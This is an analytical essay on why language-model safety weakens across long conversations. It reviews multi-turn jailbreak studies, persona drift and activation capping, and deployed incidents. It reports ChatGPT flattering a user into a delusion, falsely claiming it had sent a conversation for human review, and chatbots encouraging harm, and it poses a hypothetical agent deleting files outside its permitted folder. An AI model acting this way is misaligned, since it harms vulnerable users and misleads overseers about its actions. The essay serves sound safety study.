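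Eight models each answered all 500 scripts, which makes 4,000 conversations. The first four columns give percentages of all conversations. The last column covers only conversations with a safe first reply and gives the percentage that later became unsafe.

| Model | First reply unsafe | Second | Third | At least one | Unsafe after a safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
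| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
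| All eight | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% | 71.6% | 61.4% |

The larger number of replies only partly explains the 71.6%. If the risk had stayed at 26.4% per reply and the turns had been independent, about 60% of conversations would have contained an unsafe reply, and fewer if the failures had clustered. But the risk changed from turn to turn. After a safe first reply, the chance of an unsafe second reply was 53.7%. If the second reply was also safe, the chance of an unsafe third was only 16.6%, lower than at the first turn.

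The risk was therefore highest at the first follow-up. The later fall in risk doesn't mean that the models recovered, because the models and scripts most likely to fail had mostly done so by then. Conversations that had gone wrong usually stayed wrong, and only 495 of the 2,521 unsafe second replies were followed by a safe third one.

Testing only first replies would also have ranked some models in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first message, but after a safe start it failed in nearly every conversation. Of the 28 pairs of models, four switched order between the first column and the last. The kind of follow-up mattered more than its position. After a safe first reply, the share of unsafe second replies ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on how the person framed the question.

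The judge, GPT-4o, was fairly accurate. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations without seeing its verdicts, and it agreed with their final labels on 94.3% of replies. If anything, it was too lenient: it found an unsafe reply in 66.0% of those conversations, while the physicians found one in 70.5%. The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Jamil and Schmitt used no system prompt and switched off extended reasoning where they could, and an earlier run with less uniform settings gave quite different figures for some models, especially Grok 4.3. All eight models now have successors.

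### Fifty replies under pressure

A determined user may keep going well beyond three turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed conversations for up to 51 replies. They tested three open models on just two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who never gave up.

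For short conversations, the researchers built trees. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two responses to each, and so on until the model's sixth reply. That reply is at depth 11, because depth counts messages from both sides, and by then a tree has 2,048 branches. For long conversations, up to depth 101, they followed 2,500 unbranched paths for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that a safety classifier labelled safe.

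| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell 44 points over the first six replies and another 18 points over the next 45 replies. However, each score in the first column is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. A score of 85% therefore means 17 out of 20, and even with a score of 100%, the real failure rate could still be several per cent.

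These figures also differ from the turn-by-turn risk in the medical scripts because the conversations they cover continued after the first unsafe reply. A late unsafe reply may therefore just continue something the model had already started. We can't tell from the table how many conversations were safe throughout.

To check whether the simulated user was getting more aggressive, Salmani and Lewis ran its messages through the same classifier. The messages became milder on the whole, with about half or more labelled safe after the first 15 to 20 exchanges, while the model's replies kept getting worse. They conclude that more openly harmful requests can't explain the decline. But the classifier measures only how harmful a message looks, and a mild message can still be persuasive, especially when it builds on earlier answers. The classifier may also have judged late replies more harshly because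 of the conversation around them. Nobody checked its labels by hand, and Salmani and Lewis say their design can't isolate the effect of conversation length.

### Cisco's tests of commercial models

The networking company Cisco ran a broader comparison. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, gave each of 15 commercial models 2,006 separate harmful prompts, and then tested them in conversations with an attacker who adapted to their replies. The success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversation. Six of the models show how little one figure says about the other:

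| Model | Single prompts | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast were equally vulnerable to single prompts, but in multi-turn conversations Nova had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate in these conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%.

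All three Amazon models did better in conversation, probably because the two tests used different attacks. Extra turns and a more persistent attacker alone would be unlikely to improve the results. Cisco matched the results by model, not by request, and chose its prompts partly because they were known to work. The 22-point gap for GPT-5.4 therefore combines the effects of conversation and of different attacks. The conversation figure is also the share of attacks that succeeded. There were nearly five attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

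Cisco sells security products, including some for AI, so it benefits if customers think models need extra protection. It tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product might have. Even so, the differences between models in the same test are too large to dismiss, and a buyer who looked only at single-prompt results could easily have picked the wrong model.

### When nobody is attacking

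Models also become less reliable in ordinary conversations, where the user only wants help. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models do well when given all the instructions at once, and had a simulated user reveal the instructions in pieces, at most one per turn. In one problem, the user first asked how long it would take to make snowballs, then gave the hourly rate, the target and the number that melt in later messages. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the instructions came in a single message.

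The design rules out several explanations. The user applied no pressure. When the researchers sent the same pieces as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. Extra turns gave a model more chances to succeed rather than to fail, because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

Laban and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation by having the user repeat all the pieces of the task in a final message. GPT-4o scored 59.1% without this reminder, 76.6% with it, and 90.9% when it received the pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. The model had the same information in the last two cases, so most of the 14-point gap between them presumably comes from what it had already said and read.

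Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times to see whether the models had lost the ability to do it or had become less reliable. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. So the models could usually still do the task on a good run, but the bad runs became much worse or more common.

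These measures are imprecise for the four kinds of task that a model either passes or fails. If it passes anywhere from two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100, so a fall in its pass rate from 80% to 20% wouldn't lower its aptitude score. The result does show that most failures were on tasks the same model could also pass, but it is less informative about how often the model failed them.

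Lowering the temperature hardly helped. With temperature 0 for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points when the instruction was split across turns, compared with 3 points when it was given all at once. A small difference in an early reply can change the replies that follow.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% with a single message and 55.4% when the instructions arrived over several turns. Programming was an exception for some models, perhaps because developers now train heavily for coding in long sessions. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 96% on code with a single message and 93% over several turns.

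Some of the loss may come from the test itself. On the database tasks, five of the eight models scored either 42.1% or 43.0% in conversation, which is 45 or 46 of the same 107 tasks. Five models of different sizes from different companies would be unlikely to score so similarly unless something about the remaining tasks, or how the test scores them, made them unusually hard to pass.

Chen and colleagues also added turns that should have made no difference. In one version, the user asked two questions to clarify something they had already said, without changing it. Accuracy fell by another 4.4 points on average, and Claude Sonnet 5's score on code dropped from 88% to 58%. In another version, the user suggested a change and then rejected it, and accuracy fell by 8.1 points. Only the last reply counted, so the added turns did not give the models more chances to fail.

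Some conversations don't have this effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document just as well when they received it two sentences at a time, probably because they could translate each part without revising the rest. The loss seems greatest when a new message changes what the whole answer should be.

Tests with more natural follow-ups find smaller declines, but the declines are harder to interpret. *ToolTurns* (2026) measured how well agents handled a request and two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request, about 65% on the second and 68.6% on the third. But the judge couldn't see the results of the agent's earlier work, so it may have marked down replies that relied on them. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though this may be because patients' later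 questions are harder.

### More chances, higher risk or a better attack

A model's performance can drop sharply over a conversation even if the risk doesn't rise. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions from three medical collections. They first offered the right answer and one wrong one, rather than all the options together, then introduced the other wrong answers one at a time, asking the model each time whether to switch. A model got credit only if it kept the right answer to the end. On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.0%, which the paper calls a "conversation tax".

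Part of this drop in accuracy comes from the scoring, because each step is another chance to fail. In an extreme case, three Qwen 3 models answered Indian medical entrance questions, which have four options and so take three steps. They kept the right answer to the end about 13% of the time, close to the 12.5% that a coin flip at each step would give. They scored 61% to 70% when shown all the options together, so they evidently knew many of the answers but handled the step-by-step format badly.

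GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points, depending on the collection. It did worse when Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, which made "none of the above" the correct choice. It chose that option and kept it to the end on only 49% to 70% of questions. The paper describes this as a loss of 21 to 35 points, but the baseline figures are identical to those for ordinary accuracy for all 17 models. The baseline therefore seems to come from a different task, so the size of the loss is doubtful.

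The risk can even fall as a run continues. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, agents chose up to 20 times between taking a small reward immediately and waiting for a larger one. About 6% of the 84,540 runs failed at the first step, and about 17% failed at some point. Over the remaining 19 steps, the risk averaged less than 1% per step. The agents faced the same choice each time, with no user trying to change their minds. Most of the models were small or old, but the result is a reason not to assume that length alone makes a model less safe.

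The user's behaviour can matter more than the length of the conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* found that models were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user's latest message differed sharply from the one before. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared attacks matched for conversation length and number of attempts, and found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the conversation than on either.

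A large average increase may come mostly from a single technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether people could get an agent to make payments it shouldn't. At three of its difficulty levels, 10 of about 38,000 single-message attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of about 36,000 multi-turn attempts. One category of attempt accounted for 112 of the 130, while successes in all the other categories rose only from 9 to 18.

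For safety, the medical scripts of Jamil and Schmitt best separate these causes, because they give the risk at each turn and the user never adapts. But the second message differs from the first in wording as well as position, so it might have drawn just as many unsafe replies at the start. To check, a tester could put the person's condition, plan and follow-up question into one opening message, much as Laban and colleagues did with their split instructions. If about 63% of replies were still unsafe, the earlier exchange would have made little difference, whereas a much lower rate would mean that it had made unsafe replies more likely.

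## Why does the same model behave differently from turn to turn?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. A request may be so borderline that the model refuses or complies by chance. A bad reply may make another more likely, because each reply becomes part of the next input. The model may drift away from the character its developers trained it to have. An early instruction may lose its influence as more text follows it. More than one of these can contribute to the same failure.

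### When chance decides

Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer, and let s be the raw score of the answer minus that of the refusal. At temperature 1, the sampling rule from the opening section gives

probability of compliance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Raising s, the log-odds that the model complies, from 0 to 1 increases compliance from 50% to 73%, but the same increase in s takes a model that complies 0.1% of the time to only 0.27%. A small change in the conversation therefore shifts the compliance rate most when the model is already about as likely to comply as to refuse.

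Earlier turns can bring a request to that boundary. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user told the open model Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information. The model answered a series of unethical questions. The user then asked for some ordinary explanations, and then for help getting a fake passport. The researchers sampled the reply to that last request several times from the same history, and the model refused in half of the samples. Chance explains which answer a particular user would have got, but it doesn't explain why a model that had been almost certain to comply now refused half the time.

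### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Unsafe replies tend to follow one another. In the medical scripts from the previous section, about four in five unsafe second replies were followed by an unsafe third. But some scripts were harder than others, and a hard script could produce both failures without the first causing the second. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) raises the same problem for agents, since they make more errors on difficult tasks and also succeed at them less often.

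Researchers can test how earlier turns affect a model by changing the history while keeping the task the same. *The Cost of Failure* inserts failed actions into an agent's record, or deletes them, and compares the results with matched runs whose record is unchanged. In one version of the test, the success rate fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varies the share of wrong answers in a model's history and finds that accuracy falls as that share rises. Accuracy also falls separately as the history gets longer. Larger models lost less accuracy to length, but not to their own earlier errors. Those errors did not affect Qwen 3 models when they reasoned at length before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

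Models often repeat wrong answers that are already in the conversation. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers from the user or from their own earlier turns. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices matched one of those answers. With four options and one wrong answer shown, a random wrong choice would match it only a third of the time.

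A model can recognise a mistake and still be influenced by it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with an earlier draft that it had correctly judged to be wrong than with no draft at all, while models from the Nemotron family partly recovered and sometimes did better. Deleting the mistake from an agent's record can also backfire, as the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) indicates. If an agent has overwritten a file, deleting the record does not restore the file, and an agent with no record of the error presumably has less reason to repair it.

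Those experiments mostly concern competence. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested safety with 100 scenarios in which an agent had already taken three harmful steps, such as buying a leaked exam and studying from it. The model then chose between two safe actions and two unsafe ones. Each model saw every scenario with a neutral system prompt, and again with one added sentence requiring it to stay consistent with the earlier strategy.

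| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral prompt | Unsafe choices, told to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

For the larger Claude and GPT models, neither the history nor the added sentence was dangerous alone. When all three earlier steps were safe, all 17 models stayed at 8% or below with the added sentence. The number of unsafe steps needed also varied by model. Gemini went from 4% to 100% after one unsafe step, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one and reached 76% after two.

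The 98% figure partly measures instruction-following, because the sentence tells the model to carry on as before. The neutral prompt is a better test of whether bad examples spread by themselves, and its results depend heavily on the model. Gemini's 76% also fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options, so part of the original figure came from a preference for a position in the list. The models had reasoning switched off where possible, which may have made them more vulnerable if the Qwen 3 result holds more widely.

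Good behaviour may carry over too. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tested whether refusal, invented facts and excessive agreement with the user persist over conversations of 20 alternating turns. The carry-over weakened when the researchers built conversations from inconsistent material. A series of refusals may therefore make the next refusal more likely, but less so after the subject changes.

Feedback of this kind can raise the overall failure rate well above the chance of a first failure. Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe after a safe reply and a 60% chance after an unsafe one. Over a long conversation, the unsafe share u settles where

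u = 0.01 × (1 − u) + 0.6 × u,

which gives u = 2.4%. Chance starts every run of unsafe replies, but 60% of the unsafe replies directly follow another.

### A formula for the tipping point

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, a February 2026 preprint by Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, sets out a formula for when a chatbot will turn from acceptable answers to dangerous ones. The journal *Patterns* published the work on October 8, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Europa Press reported on the formula the same month in *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026).

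The formula concerns attention, the operation by which a language model decides how much each earlier piece of text should influence the next. Johnson and Huo represent the prompt, good content and bad content by three vectors, A, B and D. The dot product of two vectors, such as A·B, is larger the longer they are and the more closely they point the same way. After the prompt and n good phrases, attention weights the prompt by e^(A·B) and each good phrase by e^(B·B), leaving out a scaling constant. Bad content then wins when

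e^(A·B) × (A·D − A·B) + n × e^(B·B) × (B·D − B·B) > 0.

If the prompt favours good content but each good phrase favours bad content, the output tips after about

n* = [(A·B − A·D) × e^(A·B)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B)]

good phrases. For example, if the prompt favours good content by 0.3, each good phrase favours bad content by 0.1 and all the weights are equal, n* is 3. It may seem odd that a good phrase could favour a bad one, but "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat" share most of their words, so B and D can point in nearly the same direction, and D may be longer. If the prompt favours bad content from the start, the output tips immediately. If the two are nearly tied, sampling decides.

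*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes the largest test, which used seven models and three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the output would tip immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 without two borderline ones. Most of the outputs tipped immediately, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In the February tests, with six of the same models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13.

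The models were GPT-2 and other old systems with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, and they lacked the safety training that current chatbots receive. The formula also fails on negation, because it treats "the Earth is not flat" much like the false claim that it is flat. For commercial chatbots, Johnson and Huo could only compare general patterns with published test results, because they had no access to the models' internals. Their work offers a possible mechanism, but it can't yet predict when a current product will next give a bad answer.

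They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A reply was more likely to be harmful when a larger share of the earlier content was harmful, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (a ratio of 1 would mean no association). The ratio was 2.7 when the user's latest message was harmful, and 1.04 for length, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1. This is evidence against length alone being the cause. But a conversation about a delusion could contain harmful replies both early and late because of its subject, so the result doesn't show that the early ones caused the later ones.

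### Drifting from the trained character

A language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its training text, and developers then train it to behave as one of them, a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for a sign of that character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in space.

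The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and gave it 1,200 combinations of instructions and questions for each. They discarded the replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for replies in the model's normal character. The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the average role to the normal character:

v = average activations as the assistant − average activations across roles.

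A separate analysis of how the roles differ found nearly the same direction. The assistant end of that direction was near roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the other end was near roles such as bard and ghost. The researchers measure how assistant-like a reply is by projecting its activations onto v.

They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations resembling therapy and philosophical discussions of AI moved all three models away from it, even without a jailbreak attempt. Messages that disclosed distress or pressed the model about its own nature had the strongest effect. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So a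 model's position seems to depend mostly on the current message, and ordinary requests can bring it back toward the assistant end, as they did in the fake passport conversation.

The further an earlier role-playing turn had moved a model from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the next harmful question, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

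To test whether the drift causes harm, Lu and colleagues prevented it with *activation capping*. If h is the model's activation at some layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a chosen minimum, they replace h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If τ is 10 and the projection h·v is 7, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3v and brings the projection up to 10. A projection of 12 stays as it is. They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from their role-playing data and applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

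Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful character, and it did not lower scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so perhaps a quarter to a third would still work. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests, so the result would probably be somewhat weaker on new ones.

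The evidence for drift without a jailbreak comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, whereas the capped model recognised and responded to signs of serious distress. None of the three models is a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering (the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode). *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis as a scale but does not assume it is the only direction that represents the assistant.

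In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift in real coding sessions, some thousands of steps long. They paused a copy of each session at several points and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that would normally deny having preferences might now choose Python. On a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after one long session than after meaningless text of the same length.

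The change was present at the earliest measurement and did not build up. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the exact sequence of events can't have mattered much. The size of the change is uncertain, because judge models disagreed even about its direction when the researchers extended the test to 57 sessions. Naming a favourite language is harmless, so the result is little evidence about safety. It does show that coding can change how a model talks about itself, even though Lu and colleagues' shorter coding conversations hardly changed the activations.

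### Where long conversations settle

A model's drift over a conversation can be predictable. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns against either a copy of themselves or another model. They converted each reply to a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. When a model debated its copy, the replies started near those of other pairs and moved towards a region characteristic of that model. Selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds, and the pattern remained when both speakers had neutral roles.

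Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, after the states that a physical system settles into. When different models were paired, Claude Haiku strongly affected its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the debate itself. GPT-4.1 nano, by contrast, changed easily.

One of their measures is weaker than they suggest, and the repeated debates are better evidence. The measure divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both models' replies, so the value is always above 1 unless the other model's replies are all identical and lie exactly at the centre of the first model's. Two models with the same distribution of replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

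Unlike the Assistant Axis, these regions describe style and subject matter and have no inherently safe end. The two studies suggest that a user's messages can push a model away from its usual character, and that a model may settle into its own habits in a conversation without a human. Neither study shows that a model is more likely to behave unsafely once it has settled.

### Instructions that lose their hold

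Models can attend strongly to distant text, but as a conversation grows, their attention is divided among more text, and the operator's instructions usually come at the start. If attention were spread evenly, which it isn't, a 200-token instruction would get 20% of it in a conversation of 1,000 tokens but 0.4% in one of 50,000. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work that found models drifting from an assigned persona within a few turns and attributed this to falling attention to the system prompt.

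A model can become safer as an earlier instruction loses its influence. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona were at first more willing than usual to answer harmful requests. As the conversation went on, they refused more of these requests and behaved more like models without a persona. The persona's influence had apparently faded, leaving the models' ordinary safety training in effect.

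The evidence that safety instructions lose influence as a conversation moves further from them is weaker, because few experiments vary only the distance. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that longer tasks reduced performance even apart from the effect of earlier errors, but its tasks tested accuracy rather than safety. Restating the instructions also helps only partly. When Laban and colleagues split instructions across turns, repeating them all in a final message recovered about half of GPT-4o's lost performance.

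Ding and colleagues placed a reminder of about 78 tokens just before the question, and it restored assistant-like answers in nearly all the models they measured. But the reminder worked no better on formatting rules than a placebo exchange that had the same structure and didn't mention the model's character. The interruption may have helped regardless of what the reminder said.

### Telling the causes apart

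Suppose an operator tells a coding agent to change files only in one folder. The agent obeys for the first 40 steps, except for a small change outside the folder at step 30, and then deletes a file outside the folder at step 41. A tester can restore the exact state before step 41 and sample that step many times. If the agent deletes the file in 10% of the samples, it has about a 10% chance of failing at that step, and chance determined whether it failed in the original run.

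The tester can change one thing at a time to find out why the probability was as high as 10%. One version replaces step 30 with a permitted action of similar length and restores the file that step changed, so that the transcript still matches the files. If deletions become rarer, the earlier violation made the later one more likely. Another version repeats the folder rule just before step 41, and a control puts an irrelevant reminder of the same length there instead. If only the real reminder helps, the rule was probably influencing the model less by that point, although the reminder could also have counteracted the bad example from step 30.

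Testing for a change of character requires access to the model's activations. The tester can measure whether the activations at step 41 lie unusually far from the assistant end of the axis, then check whether capping them prevents the deletion. Salmani and Lewis attribute the decline in their long adversarial conversations to earlier requests, concessions and unsafe replies that remain in the context, but they did not test this by replacing any of them.

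Such comparisons take many samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% at the usual significance level, a tester needs about 430 samples of each version, and for a fall from 1% to 0.5%, about 4,700.

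## What has occasional failure looked like in deployed systems?

Outsiders usually learn about failures in deployed products from company disclosures or from chat logs that users chose to share. These records can reveal failures that laboratory tests missed, but they rarely show how often the same situation ended well. Outsiders can't estimate this themselves by returning to the turn before the failure and sampling the model's response a few hundred times.

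### Long conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, earlier than planned, because people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are more dependable in short conversations than in long ones, because the effects of safety training can weaken as messages accumulate. ChatGPT might correctly respond to a user's first mention of suicide with a hotline number, but much later in the same conversation give a reply that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also found that the filter meant to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. The company gave no failure rates for short or long conversations, so we don't know how common the problem was.

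OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of satisfactory responses in suicide-related cases rose from 77% to 91%, and OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%.

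In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes. It had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request that might look harmless by itself. It had also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a separate model writes and that ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports these improvements in safe responses:

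| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI compared ChatGPT with its performance before the changes, using internal tests that imitate high-risk situations and are meant to be difficult. It doesn't give the starting levels or the number of test conversations. "Improved by 50%" most naturally means that the share of safe responses rose by half, for instance from 40% to 60%. In that case, the share started at two-thirds or lower, so at least a third of the earlier responses in that test weren't the safe ones OpenAI intended. If the figure means 50 percentage points, the share started at 50% or lower. The earlier model could have scored above two-thirds only if OpenAI means that unsafe responses fell by half, which is how it expressed the October gains.

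The size of the improvement in October's suicide-related figures depends heavily on how it is measured. The rise in satisfactory responses from 77% to 91% is a gain of 14 percentage points, a relative increase of 18%, or a 61% fall in unsatisfactory responses.

The May figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of over 95% reliability in long conversations, because a score of 95% can't rise by 50%. Unless the 50% refers to a fall in unsafe responses, either the May tests must have been harder or the model must have become less reliable. The two announcements therefore don't show a trend, and neither gives the failure rate in ordinary use.

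OpenAI checked the summaries for side effects. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without them. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes that could affect later conversations.

### What individual chat logs show

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a conversation of more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the record with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had made discoveries on which the fate of the world depended. The conversation took about 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*), and the delusion lasted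 around three weeks.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT claimed to have sent the conversation for human review and repeated the claim when he asked again hours later. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with advice on things like changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

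Adler also applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. The failure was systematic within this conversation. It may still have been occasional across all ChatGPT conversations, in which case most users would never have seen it.

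The case doesn't establish that the length of the conversation caused the failure. Nolan cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said the model agreed with Brooks too readily, and such a model might have behaved much the same from early on. Google's Gemini helped Brooks escape the delusion, but it was a different model and also hadn't spent weeks in conversation with him, so we can't tell which difference mattered. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

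Adler examined this record because the conversation had gone badly wrong, so it can't tell us how often that happens. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had more data but a similar problem of selection. They studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, apparently the same group whose chatbot replies Johnson and Huo analysed. The table shows how the chatbots responded when users expressed thoughts of harm:

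| User's message | Number of messages | Chatbot discouraged harm | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 69 | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts about others | 82 | 16.7% | 33.3% |

(For suicidal thoughts, the third column includes referring the user to outside help.)

The chatbots didn't respond to these disclosures consistently, but the messages differed in wording and history, so the variation isn't all chance. The encouragement rate of 9.9% is also only about seven responses out of 69, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 5% to 19%. The range should be wider than that, because one person may have written several of the messages.

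The rates are probably higher than they would be among all users, since someone whose chatbot responded well has less reason to report harm. Moore and colleagues also advise caution about proportions based on language models' labels, as theirs are. Their results can help a company decide what to look for in a larger and more representative set of conversations, which probably only the company has.

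### An agent that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI described failures by an internal model built to work independently for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the persistence that makes such a model useful also gives it more opportunities to act wrongly.

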